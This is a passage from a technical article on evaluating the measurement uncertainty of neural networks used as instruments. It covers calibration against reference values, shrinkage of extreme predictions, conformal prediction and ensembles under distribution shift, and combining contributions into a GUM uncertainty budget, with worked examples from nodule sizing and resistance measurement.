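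Finally, the team measured a real resistor with a nominal value of 1,100 Ω. They propagated the instruments' uncertainties through the formula and both networks, using a million Monte Carlo draws for each. The first network's result was incompatible with the formula's result. The second network's result agreed with the formula's, and its model uncertainty was smaller than the uncertainty from the inputs.

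This is good evidence that the procedure can expose a poor network, but the test was narrow. The team measured only one resistor, and its value and all 50 calibration values were in both training sets. The calibration therefore could not show how the first network performed at 150 Ω or 1,050 Ω, halfway between the values it was trained on. Reference values between the training values would have tested this.

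### One prediction or the mean of thirty

The third step of the procedure has a more serious weakness. Let s be the standard deviation of the 30 outputs at one reference value. If their errors are independent, the variances add, so the sum of n outputs has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n²:

variance of the mean = ns²/n² = s²/n

The standard deviation of the mean is s/√n. The original GUM (JCGM, 2008) uses s to describe the variability of single observations and s/√n to describe how well their mean is known. For n = 30, s is about 5.5 times as large as s/√n.

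Angrisani and colleagues define their standard uncertainty as "the dispersion of the prediction mean", which is s/√30. That is the right uncertainty for the bias, since it shows how precisely 30 trials determine the network's average error at that point. Someone who uses the network, however, has a single output, which differs from the average by a typical amount s. After a correction for bias, the uncertainty of one output is:

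u = √(s² + s²/30) = 1.02 s

If the second network's outputs had a spread of 17 Ω at every resistance, s/√30 would be 3.1 Ω. The 1% target at 1,100 Ω is 11 Ω, so the network would pass if judged by s/√30 and fail if judged by the full spread. It would meet the target above about 310 Ω using s/√30, but only above about 1,700 Ω using the full spread. The 17 Ω is an average over the whole range and includes bias, so the real spread at 1,100 Ω could be much smaller or larger. The network may well meet its target there, but a calibration based on s/√30 does not show that it does.

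The group's next paper, *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements* (Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues, 2026), does not settle whether the model uncertainty is s or s/√30. It attributes the uncertainty to the dispersion of the predictions, which could mean s, but its results suggest s/√30. The paper assigns a model uncertainty of only about 0.3 percentage points to a network that estimates battery charge with a root mean squared error of 2.69 points. Multiplying 0.3 by √30 (about 5.5) gives about 1.6 points, which is much easier to reconcile with the overall error.

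Dividing by √30 is justified if the user also averages 30 outputs with independent errors. With the bridge circuit, that would mean measuring the same resistor with 30 different settings of the other three. Scanning one patient 30 times would not be enough. The nodule keeps its shape and surroundings, so part of the network's error is the same in every scan.

### From a prediction back to the true value

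Even with the correct s, the calibration describes the outputs to expect for a known true value. To work out which true values could have produced a given output, the user also needs to know how common each true value is.

Suppose every crack in a plant is either 2 mm or 4 mm deep. Calibration has shown that the network reads the correct depth half the time, 1 mm low a quarter of the time, and 1 mm high a quarter of the time. It now reads 3 mm, which could be a 2 mm crack read high or a 4 mm crack read low.

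Suppose two plants use the same network with the same calibration. The first has 900 shallow cracks and 100 deep ones, of which 225 shallow cracks and 25 deep ones will read 3 mm. A crack with that reading has a 90% chance of being shallow, and the average true depth of such cracks is 2.2 mm. The second plant has 500 of each, so a crack that reads 3 mm is equally likely to be shallow or deep, and the average true depth is 3.0 mm.

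### Why networks shrink extreme values

A network's estimates depend on the population it was trained on. Developers usually train networks to minimise squared error. When the input does not fully determine a nodule's size, the output that minimises squared error is the average true size of the training cases that look like it. Most cases that look like an unusually large nodule are somewhat smaller nodules that noise has made look large, so the output is too low. Similarly, the output is too high for an unusually small nodule.

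Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives the size of the effect for a straight-line model with one noisy input. The fitted slope is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. Noise increases that variance but leaves the covariance unchanged, so it multiplies the slope by:

λ = 1/(1 + (σ_noise/σ_range)²)

Here σ_range is the standard deviation of the true input values. Suppose the training nodules have a mean diameter of 12 mm and a standard deviation of 4 mm, and that scan noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 mm to the apparent size. Then λ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Nodules of 20 mm are 8 mm above the mean, but the network's estimates for them average 18.4 mm, only 6.4 mm above it. Its estimates for 4 mm nodules average 5.6 mm.

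Neural networks can fit far more than a straight line, but their predictions can still span too narrow a range when their inputs are noisy. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), a network with over 4,000 weights learned y = 2x from noisy values of x. The slope of its predictions against the true values was about 0.9 when the range was three times the noise, 0.5 when the range equaled the noise, and 0.1 when the range was 0.3 times the noise. All three slopes agree with the formula. More training data and better labels do not remove this effect, because the noise is in the inputs. Angrisani and colleagues saw something similar in their power-plant example, where most outputs fell in a narrower band than the true values.

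Developers often report R², which provides a quick check for shrinkage towards the mean. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. For a network that has reached the smallest possible squared error, the slope of its outputs against the true values equals R². An R² of 0.8 therefore implies that such a network understates departures from the mean by a fifth on average. For the second resistance network, R² is about 0.9998, and the corresponding uniform shrinkage would move the extreme values by only 0.4 Ω, so the resistance experiment was an easy case in this respect.

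Shrinkage also affects measurements of growth. A constant bias cancels when one scan's measurement is subtracted from another's, but a slope of 0.8 makes 1.0 mm of growth appear as 0.8 mm on average.

### Inverting the calibration line

The simplest remedy is to measure the shrinkage and reverse it. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, do this for networks that estimate household wealth from satellite images. On held-out data they fit a line to the outputs r as a function of the true values T, and then solve it for T:

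r = kT + m, so T = (r − m)/k

PTB's *Regression*, a page from Germany's national metrology institute, describes the same use of a fitted line for ordinary instruments, but notes that the GUM gives little guidance on regression. In the nodule example, k = 0.8 and m = 2.4 mm, so an output of 18.4 mm becomes 20.0 mm. The correction also divides the scatter by k, which increases the scatter because k is less than 1. The table compares the two values at the hospital that supplied the training scans and at a referral hospital whose nodules average 20 mm, again with a standard deviation of 4 mm.

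| | Raw output | Inverted value |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading for 20 mm nodules | 18.4 mm | 20.0 mm |
| Scatter for nodules of one size | 1.6 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Typical error, training hospital | 1.8 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Typical error, referral hospital | 2.4 mm | 2.0 mm |

The raw output has the smaller error for patients like those in the training set, so a developer who looks only at average error on them would see no reason to correct it. The inverted value is the better measurement result because it has the same error at both hospitals, and a patient's result should not depend on which other patients the hospital treats.

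A laboratory can fit the outputs as a function of the true values, or the true values as a function of the outputs. If it uses patients like those in the training set, the second fit has a slope of 1.0 and there appears to be nothing to correct. Both fits are valid, but the second describes the average true size for a given output in that population. The first holds for any mix of sizes, so it is the one to use for a calibration certificate. Authors use "inverse regression" and "inverse calibration" for either procedure, so a report should state which variable was fitted as a function of the other.

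Sometimes the user does want the average true value in a particular population. Pettersson and colleagues use a result called Tweedie's formula for this. With the intercept m included, it is:

expected T = (r − m + s²g)/k

Here s is the scatter of the outputs for one true value, and g is the slope of the logarithm of the outputs' probability density at r. The slope is negative where slightly smaller outputs are more common than slightly larger ones. At the training hospital, g is −0.5 per mm at an output of 18.4 mm, so the expected true diameter is also 18.4 mm. At the referral hospital, 18.4 mm is the most common output, so g is zero and the expected true diameter is 20.0 mm. The referral hospital can estimate g from a large collection of its own outputs, so it needs no new reference values. The formula assumes that errors are normally distributed and that k and s are the same at both hospitals.

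Ting warns that noise usually differs from case to case, so one global correction can introduce new systematic errors. For example, if a network shrinks low-dose scans more than full-dose scans, a line fitted to both will undercorrect the low-dose scans and overcorrect the full-dose ones. Fitting a separate curve for each scanning protocol would avoid this.

### Reducing the shrinkage in the network

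Other remedies change the network or its inputs. Less noisy inputs help, as do several inputs that carry the same information with independent noise. When Ting simulated estimating a star's iron content from its spectrum at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the slope rose from 0.63 with 10 points of the spectrum to 0.85 with 100. Ting also suggests forward models, which predict the observed signal from the quantity of interest. The user then searches for the value that best explains the observation, taking its noise into account.

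Ting's method, LatentNN, treats the true inputs as unknowns and estimates them together with the network's weights. With 10 or 30 points of a spectrum, it kept the slope at about 0.95 or higher at every noise level tested. With only 3 points and 10% noise, the slope was about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for a standard network. The method needs a good estimate of the input noise, because underestimating the noise corrects too little and overestimating it can correct too much. A network trained this way still needs calibration to show how much shrinkage remains.

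### How many reference points a curve needs

Fitting a straight line takes far fewer than 1,500 trials because the line has only two parameters. Suppose a laboratory uses ten evenly spaced sizes from 4 to 22 mm, with four different objects of each size. If the scatter s is the same at all sizes, the standard uncertainty of the fitted line is s/√40, or 0.16 s, in the middle of the range and about 0.3 s at the ends. Combining even the larger figure with the scatter of a single output gives a total only 4% above s. With s = 1.6 mm, the slope has a standard uncertainty of 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.8 from 1.0. Ten sizes are also enough to reveal any clear curvature.

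Estimating the scatter takes more data. For normally distributed errors, the relative uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from n readings is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 35% for five readings, 24% for ten and 13% for thirty. If the scatter is the same across the range, the laboratory can pool all its readings, as JCGM allows for well-characterised measurements, and forty in total are enough. If the scatter grows with size, each size needs its own estimate, and thirty readings at each of ten sizes makes 300. For nodules, that means 300 different objects or patients, because repeated scans of one sphere measure only repeatability.

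These numbers are valid only if the reference values are much more certain than the outputs. Random errors in the reference values flatten the calibration line, just as noisy inputs flatten a network's response. Suppose the references are single readings by radiologists with a scatter of 1.5 mm, and the true sizes have a standard deviation of 4 mm. A network with no shrinkage would then appear to have a slope of 16/(16 + 2.25) = 0.88, and inverting the line would exaggerate the differences between nodules by 14%. If the reference is the average of nine readers, the apparent slope is 0.98.

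Fitting methods that allow for uncertainty in both variables avoid this error, provided the laboratory knows those uncertainties. *The GUM perspective on straight-line errors-in-variables regression* (Klauenberg, Martens and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which ISO/TS 28037, the international specification for such fits, routinely understates the uncertainty of the fitted line by several percent. This understatement is small compared with the factor of 5.5 between s and s/√30.

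## What machine-learning uncertainty methods can and cannot supply

A calibration curve gives every nodule of the same size the same uncertainty, even though a 10 mm nodule with a sharp edge is easier to measure than one beside a blood vessel in a noisy scan. Some machine-learning methods estimate a separate uncertainty for each output, but each method covers only some of the contributions that belong in an uncertainty budget.

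### Predicted variance

The cheapest method gives the network a second output, so that it produces both a diameter μ and a variance σ² for each scan. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, a guide from European metrology institutes, give the quantity that training minimises. For a label y it is, apart from a constant:

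½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

A larger σ² reduces the second term but increases the first. The sum is smallest when σ² equals the average squared difference between label and output among cases that look alike. If labels for blurred nodules typically differ from the outputs by 1.5 mm, the network learns to give blurred nodules a σ of about 1.5 mm.

This σ could serve as the budget entry for the scatter of single outputs, but it describes the spread of the labels, which includes the readers' random errors. If σ is 1.0 mm and the readers' random error is 0.8 mm, the part that concerns the nodule's size is √(1.0² − 0.8²) = 0.6 mm. This σ also leaves out any bias that all the readers share. The method treats the weights as exactly known, so it covers aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic. The network is trained once and run once per scan, so the method needs little more computation than an ordinary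 network.

If the stated variances are too small or too large overall, developers can multiply them all by one factor, the average of (y − μ)²/σ² over held-out cases. A factor of 4 doubles every σ. The scaling improves probability calibration on average, but it cannot correct a σ that is too small for small nodules and too large for big ones.

### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble addresses the missing epistemic part. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and uses their average output. The variance of the result has two parts:

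u² = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted diameters

Suppose five networks estimate the diameter of one nodule as 19.0, 19.5, 20.0, 20.5 and 21.0 mm, each with σ = 0.7 mm. The variance of the diameters is 0.50 mm² and the average predicted variance is 0.49 mm², so u, the square root of their sum, is 1.0 mm. It would be wrong to divide the standard deviation of the diameters by √5, as one would for five independent readings, because all five networks learned from the same scans and labels.

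The disagreement among the networks could fill part of the line for model uncertainty, but it omits every error that they share. If noisy inputs make one network report 20 mm nodules as 18.4 mm on average, the other four will underestimate them by about as much, and the close agreement will wrongly suggest that the uncertainty is low. Training and running five networks also takes five times as much computation as one.

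Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network. Each time the network processes a scan, the software switches off a random selection of its internal nodes, and the spread of the outputs over many runs replaces the disagreement between networks. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, used 100 runs per prediction. The size of the spread depends on the fraction of nodes switched off, which the developer chooses. Harris and colleagues note that the thinned networks all come from one trained network and may differ too little from each other.

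A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Bayes' rule starts from a prior distribution, chosen before training, and updates it with the training examples. The spread of outputs over plausible weights is the epistemic uncertainty. Developers cannot compute the updated distribution exactly for a network with millions of weights, so they approximate it with a simpler one, often an independent normal distribution for each weight. The resulting uncertainty depends on both the prior and the approximation. As with an ensemble, each prediction takes many runs, and the result goes on the same line of the uncertainty budget and leaves out the same shared errors.

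### Quantile regression and conformal prediction

Quantile regression trains a network to output the ends of an interval. For the upper end of a 95% interval, the training penalty is 0.975 per millimetre when the label lies above the output and 0.025 per millimetre when it lies below. These penalties balance when 97.5% of labels lie below the output. The lower end swaps the two penalties. The interval can be asymmetric, which suits skewed errors, but converting it to a standard uncertainty requires assuming a distribution shape. Like predicted variance, quantile regression describes the scatter of labels but omits uncertainty about the weights, and it requires training the network once and running it once per estimate.

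Conformal prediction works with any trained model. The split version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on them and record the absolute difference between each output and its label.
3. Sort the differences and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired coverage. Call it q.
4. Report each later result as the output ± q.

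Suppose a hospital sets aside 19 nodules and wants 90% coverage. Then q is the 18th smallest difference, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest differences are 1.6, 1.9 and 2.7 mm, q is 1.9 mm, and an output of 12.0 mm becomes an interval from 10.1 to 13.9 mm.

The method relies on a counting argument. If the new nodule comes from the same source as the 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds q only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 10%. In general, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) for any model and any distribution of errors, but a poor model has a large q. A finite 99% interval needs at least 99 cases, so with 19 cases the interval would be infinitely wide.

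The 90% is the average coverage over all the sets of 19 nodules that the hospital might have drawn. The true coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With 999 nodules, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. A laboratory that issues a certificate calibrates once, so it needs the larger set.

The guarantee also applies to whatever the labels record, so if radiologists supplied them, the interval contains a radiologist's reading 90% of the time. If the laboratory instead uses independent reference values with small uncertainty, q covers the network's bias, scatter and model uncertainty together, and conformal prediction comes close to a metrological calibration. Because q gives only their combined size, it is better suited to checking the total of an uncertainty budget than to supplying a single entry. The method adds negligible computation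 but requires setting aside labelled cases. Lawal and colleagues held back 20% of their training data for it.

Plain split conformal prediction gives every case an interval of the same width. One variant divides each difference by the network's predicted σ before sorting, and reports μ ± qσ. Another starts from a quantile-regression interval and moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount. Both keep the coverage guarantee and let the width vary from case to case, but how well the width reflects each case's uncertainty depends on the underlying network.

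### Coverage that fails for small lesions

Marginal coverage is the fraction of all cases whose interval contains the correct value. Conditional coverage is the same fraction for one kind of case, such as nodules under 6 mm. Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage.

Suppose 95% of the nodules in a calibration set are 20 mm in diameter and 5% are 5 mm, and the network's diameter errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm at both sizes. If the developer uses percentage errors, as is common for volumes, the 95% conformal interval is ±5.7%. This is ±1.14 mm for the 20 mm nodules, which covers 98% of them, and ±0.29 mm for the 5 mm nodules, which covers 43%. Overall coverage is 95%, as guaranteed, but more than half of the intervals for the small nodules miss the true diameter.

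A method can fail completely on a rarer group without visibly affecting the average. If 1% of the flaws in a set of welds are of an unusual type, a method that covers 96% of the others and none of the unusual ones still has marginal coverage of 95%.

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, compared methods on pulse signals, including the detection of an irregular heart rhythm. According to the summary by Harris and colleagues, corrections after training made the class probabilities reliable overall but left them unreliable for individual classes, with a bias towards the dominant class. According to the guide, a diagnosis based on one prediction depends on the reliability of that prediction's uncertainty, and good metrics for that reliability do not yet exist.

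No method can guarantee the right coverage for every possible input from a finite number of cases, but a developer can run the conformal procedure separately for each group that matters. A 95% interval needs at least 19 cases in the group, and with only 19, q is the largest error. Checking the coverage takes more cases, because with 20 small nodules, chance could easily produce the difference between 95% coverage (19 hits on average) and 85% coverage (17 hits).

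### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The counting argument requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A change of scanner breaks this condition. If a hospital switches to low-dose scans and normally distributed errors double in size, an interval that covered 95% of nodules will cover only 67%. Because q does not change, the reported interval does not show the loss of coverage.

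Lawal and colleagues tested twelve methods under such changes on seven public engineering datasets. They first split the data at random, as most earlier comparisons did. They then applied a mild shift, concentrating the test cases at one end of a physical variable but keeping some overlap with the training cases. Finally, they applied a severe shift, such as training on concrete up to 28 days old and predicting the strength of older concrete, or training on jet engines with one type of fault and testing on engines that could also have another. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

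| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance (tree model) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Quantile-regression network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% |
| Split conformal (tree model) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
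| Conformalised quantile regression (tree model) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |

The rows for tree models need careful reading because these models repeat the last value they learned when inputs fall beyond their training range. One conformalised tree model, trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing, predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, where the true average was 25.4. The ensemble of neural networks followed the trend more closely, predicting 24.5. A conformal interval around a neural network might have kept its coverage further beyond the training range, but also without a guarantee.

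An interval can contain the true value and still be too wide to be useful. In a dataset on ship engines, a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that becomes less certain with distance from its training data, covered every severe-shift case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of the quantity being estimated. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also shows, in a simple curve-fitting example, that uncertainty estimates depend on the method. A Gaussian process, a conformal interval, a Bayesian network and an ensemble gave similar bands inside the training region and visibly different ones outside it.

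The deep ensemble was more useful. Its intervals were too narrow under severe shift, but they were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error. A hospital could therefore use disagreement among the ensemble's members to decide which scans a radiologist should measure again, even if it could not trust the stated size of the uncertainty.

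A weighted form of conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and returns an infinite interval if there are too few. Under severe shift, it returned infinite intervals for 85% of cases on average. An infinite interval amounts to "no result", which is a legitimate outcome for a measurement. However, the finite intervals could also be wrong. For old concrete, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those contained the true value. It also cannot detect a change in the relation between input and output if the new inputs resemble the calibration inputs.

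Exchangeability can fail without any change in the equipment. The jet-engine data contained many readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues drew the calibration set at random from all readings, the model had already seen other readings from the same engines, so its errors on that set were unusually small. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than when they set aside whole engines for calibration, and up to 12 points lower in the worst subgroup. A hospital should keep all scans of a patient on the same side of the split, and a plant should do the same with all readings of a pipe. In the blood-pressure tests that Harris and colleagues summarise, reliability was worst for people whose data the network had not seen in training, and corrections after training generally did not improve it.

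### A benchmark with a known answer

A network can pass a coverage test against noisy labels even when its model uncertainty is badly underestimated. Suppose the diameter labels have a random error of 0.8 mm, and the network's error is 0.3 mm but its stated model uncertainty is only 0.1 mm. The stated total is √(0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.81 mm and the real total is 0.85 mm, so a nominal 95% interval covers 94% of the labels. A nominal 95% interval for the true diameter, built from the 0.1 mm alone, covers only 49%.

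Germany's metrology institute, PTB, designed a benchmark that avoids this problem. Schmähling, Martin and Elster (2021), in *A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression*, generated data from formulas of the form:

y = γ₁G₁(x) + γ₂G₂(x) + … + noise

The functions G can be as complicated as the tester likes, but y depends linearly on the constants γ. Someone who knows the functions can therefore calculate the exact Bayesian uncertainty of the curve at any x. The 95% intervals from this calculation contain the true curve in 95% of repetitions. No unbiased estimate has a smaller correct standard uncertainty, so a network with a smaller stated uncertainty is either biased or overconfident.

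In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 50 noisy points from a sum of four sine waves between −4 and 4, then tested them between −6 and 6. They repeated this 50 times with fresh noise, retraining every network each time. They compared three versions of dropout with three kinds of 120-network ensemble. Two of the ensembles used resampled data or deliberately perturbed examples to make their members differ more.

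Inside the training range, all the networks' errors grew as the waves became faster. The uncertainty from dropout hardly grew, so its coverage fell far below 95%. The two more varied ensembles stayed near 95%, except for the fastest waves, where they overstated their uncertainty and covered almost 100%. At a test point outside the range, only the ensembles had adequate coverage. In a second experiment, with polynomials in several variables, every network method had poor coverage at the point outside the training range.

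Dropout did badly in the PTB test but reached 96% coverage on the random splits of Lawal and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because Lawal and colleagues measured how often the intervals contained the noisy labels and included the predicted variance in those intervals, while PTB tested only the epistemic uncertainty against the true curve. The PTB test is therefore the relevant one for the model-uncertainty line of a budget. Its results favour ensembles, but the ensemble had 120 networks, far more than the usual five, and the networks and problems were small.

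### NPL's seven requirements

NPL has set out seven requirements that a method must meet before metrologists can use it. As Adel and colleagues explain, two concern the model, which must neither underfit (miss real relationships in the data) nor overfit. Three concern the sources of uncertainty: random effects, insufficient training data, and uncertainty in the inputs, which must propagate to the output. The last two require the method to be principled, with a clear probabilistic meaning, and scalable to large networks. NPL did not grade individual methods. The grades below follow from the formulas and tests described above and assume that the dropout, ensemble and Bayesian networks also predict a variance.

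| Method | Detects underfitting | Detects overfitting | Random effects | Insufficient data | Input uncertainty | Principled | Scalable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Bayesian network | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
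| Quantile regression | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Split conformal | On average | On average | On average | No | No | Yes, if exchangeable | Yes |

Conformal prediction accounts for a poor model only on average, because the model's errors make q larger but the same q applies to every case. It does not account for insufficient data, because plain split conformal intervals do not widen for an unfamiliar scan. A Bayesian neural network would be fully principled if the calculation were exact, but the approximations needed to make it practical leave it less principled.

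The input column shows the most serious gap for metrology. The predicted variance reflects the typical noise of the training scans, but none of these methods in its standard form uses the stated uncertainty of a particular new input. If a scanner's image elements have a certified uncertainty of 1%, dropout does not include that 1% in the uncertainty of the result. Errors-in-variables networks and nested Monte Carlo calculations can include it, but they require more computation.

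### Predicting an instrument's uncertainty

A network can also learn to predict uncertainty as it would any other quantity. In *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology*, Kucharski, Gąska and colleagues (2025) collected records from five types of instrument that measure roughness or roundness. Each record listed the measured values, their reported standard uncertainties, and details such as the material and filter settings. They trained networks to predict the values and, separately, the reported uncertainties.

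For the two roughness parameters, the predicted uncertainties closely matched the reported ones, with R² of 0.99 or higher. Such a network predicts the uncertainty a laboratory would have recorded. That can help someone choose an instrument before a measurement, but it is not the uncertainty of the network's own predictions. The network for the roughness parameter Ra had a root-mean-square error of 0.37 µm. If an instrument's reported uncertainty were 0.05 µm, predicting that value perfectly would give no information about the 0.37 µm error.

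If a laboratory omits a contribution to uncertainty from all its records, a network trained on them will omit it too, and a high R² will not reveal the omission. For roundness, R² was 0.99 for the measured value but only 0.49 for the reported uncertainty. The paper attributes the lower figure partly to differences between instruments and sites, and partly to incomplete uncertainty budgets.

Kucharski and colleagues used quantile regression to evaluate their predictions. The intervals had a nominal coverage of 90%, but contained 98% of the values for Ra, 30% for the second roughness parameter and 15% for roundness. A conformal adjustment brought all three to about 90%. The adjusted intervals describe how closely the networks reproduce the instruments' readings. A full uncertainty budget for a predicted roughness would add the instrument's own uncertainty, including any contributions missing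 from its records.

### Outputs that are classes

Some networks classify a flaw instead of estimating its size. A class such as "crack" or "pore" is a nominal property, which has no magnitude, so it cannot have a standard deviation. The VIM's third edition does not count assigning a class as measurement, though some NIST publications do. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, published by NPL in 2025, proposes stating the uncertainty as the full list of class probabilities.

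Summarising a classifier's uncertainty in a single number loses information. NPL compares two outputs for a six-class problem. The first gives 50% to one class and 10% to each of the others. The second gives 50% to one class, 46% to another and 1% to each of the remaining four. A summary based only on the top probability gives both an uncertainty of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy, which uses all the probabilities, gives 0.84 for the first and 0.50 for the second on the same scale. Neither summary shows which classes are in contention. An inspector needs to know this because confusing a crack with a harmless mark matters, even if confusing two kinds of crack may not.

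The full list also allows the doubt about the class to pass into later measurements. If class k has probability pₖ and leads to a value μₖ with standard uncertainty σₖ, the framework gives:

mean = Σ pₖμₖ, variance = Σ pₖ(σₖ² + μₖ²) − mean²

Suppose a network gives a 75% probability that an ultrasound echo comes from a crack and a 25% probability that it comes from a pore. The estimated depth is 3.0 mm for a crack and 1.0 mm for a pore, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 mm. Combining the two cases gives a mean depth of 2.5 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.92 mm, about three times the uncertainty when the type of flaw is known. A depth of 2.5 mm is unlikely for either type, so the two depths and their probabilities are more useful to an engineer than the combined estimate.

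The framework identifies five sources of uncertainty about an input's class: uncertain training data, inputs that do not determine the class, the choice of model, the fitted weights, and uncertain new inputs. Monte Carlo dropout does not account for the choice of model and does not explicitly treat input uncertainty. A Bayesian classifier of land cover in satellite images modelled four of the five sources, but it still performed worse when conditions changed. It misclassified 1.2% of test pixels from the year of its training data and 5.7% from the following year. The score for its probabilities worsened from 0.08 to 0.57, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always giving each class's overall frequency as its probability.

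Class probabilities need their own test of probability calibration. The usual test, expected calibration error, groups cases by their highest class probability and compares that probability with the fraction of correct answers, ignoring the other classes. Thompson and Desai (2026) at NPL extend this test in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*. They sort each case's probabilities from largest to smallest and count how often the true class was the network's first choice, second choice and so on. They then calculate a measure of variation, such as entropy, for both the average predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, and compare the two values.

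Suppose a network always assigns its three choices probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but they are right 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. Expected calibration error is zero despite the mismatch. The entropy is 0.82 for the assigned probabilities and 0.86 for the observed frequencies, so variation calibration error, a new metric that compares the two, detects the fault. In simulations with perfectly calibrated probabilities and up to ten million cases, this metric fell towards zero, as it should, while an older entropy-based metric did not.

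However, entropy does not depend on the order of the probabilities. If the second choice were right 10% of the time and the third 30%, the two entropies would be equal and the new metric would also be zero. An inspector who acts on the second most likely type of flaw should therefore compare the frequencies for each rank directly.

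## Combining the contributions into an uncertainty budget

Calibration gives the bias and scatter of a network's outputs, and methods such as ensembles estimate part of the same uncertainty for each output. A complete uncertainty budget also includes the uncertainties of the inputs, the reference values and the definition of the quantity being measured. The GUM gives rules for combining these contributions in an ordinary measurement model, but metrologists disagree about whether those rules already cover a learned model.

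### Does the GUM cover learned models?

Angrisani and colleagues (2026) extend the VIM's assumption of negligible definitional uncertainty to a network's model uncertainty. In their strict reading, the GUM applies directly only if the model uncertainty is negligible. If more data and better training cannot make it small enough, the ordinary GUM procedure understates the measurement uncertainty.

NPL's *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* takes a broader view, in which the GUM can treat a model's parameters as input quantities with their own uncertainties and covariances (measures of how far two errors vary together). A network's weights are parameters, so the GUM can "in principle" handle any learned model that outputs a quantity.

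GUM-6, JCGM's 2020 guide to measurement models, mostly supports NPL. It allows a model to be an algorithm and covers empirical models, such as the equation that converts a platinum thermometer's resistance into temperature using constants from calibration. The model need not be perfect. When someone uses a simplified model because a better one is impractical, JCGM asks them to evaluate the resulting uncertainty as far as possible and add a term for it.

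NPL's "in principle" is an important qualification, however. A network with a million weights has about 500 billion distinct covariances, which no laboratory can evaluate directly. Even a complete set would not reveal a bias shared by all the training labels. A more practical approach is to put the error on the output, as JCGM recommends for effects that are hard to assign to an input:

y = f(x₁, …, x_N) + c + e

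Here f is the trained network, c is the correction from calibration, and e is the remaining model error, which has an expected value of zero and a standard uncertainty taken from the calibration.

Angrisani and colleagues also use an error term. They note that training choices do not change the definition of the measurand, which weakens their case for applying the VIM's condition on definitional uncertainty to model error. The GUM therefore covers a learned model if the budget includes e. Omitting e has little effect when the model's contribution is small. If that contribution is a third of the inputs' contribution, the total falls by only 5%.

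### Carrying input uncertainty through the network

The gradient method applies the law of propagation of uncertainty to the network. With correlated inputs, the law is:

u²(f) = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ gⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each gradient gᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to input i, and u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the covariance of inputs i and j, or the squared standard uncertainty of input i when i = j. Backpropagation, which developers use to adjust weights during training, also gives the gradients for all the inputs at once, so the method is fast even for a large image.

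Gradient-based propagation can fail because a network is not linear. Many networks contain ReLU nodes, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. The gradient describes such a node only on the side of zero where the measured value falls. The table shows the effect for one node whose input has a standard uncertainty of 1. The exact values follow from formulas in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026).

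| Input to the node | Output, gradient method | Output, exact mean and standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0, with u = 0 | 0.20, with u = 0.41 |
| +0.5 | 0.50, with u = 1.00 | 0.70, with u = 0.74 |
| +3.0 | 3.00, with u = 1.00 | 3.00, with u = 1.00 |

The gradient method gives an uncertainty of zero just below the bend and overstates the uncertainty by a third just above it. It is accurate far from the bend, so it works best when the input uncertainties are small.

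These errors do not always spoil the final output. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, compared the gradient method with Monte Carlo sampling on networks with a similar bend. The two methods agreed closely even for large changes in the input, because errors at individual nodes tended to cancel as they passed through the layers. However, their networks had learned mathematical operators, so a laboratory cannot assume the same cancellation for CT scans.

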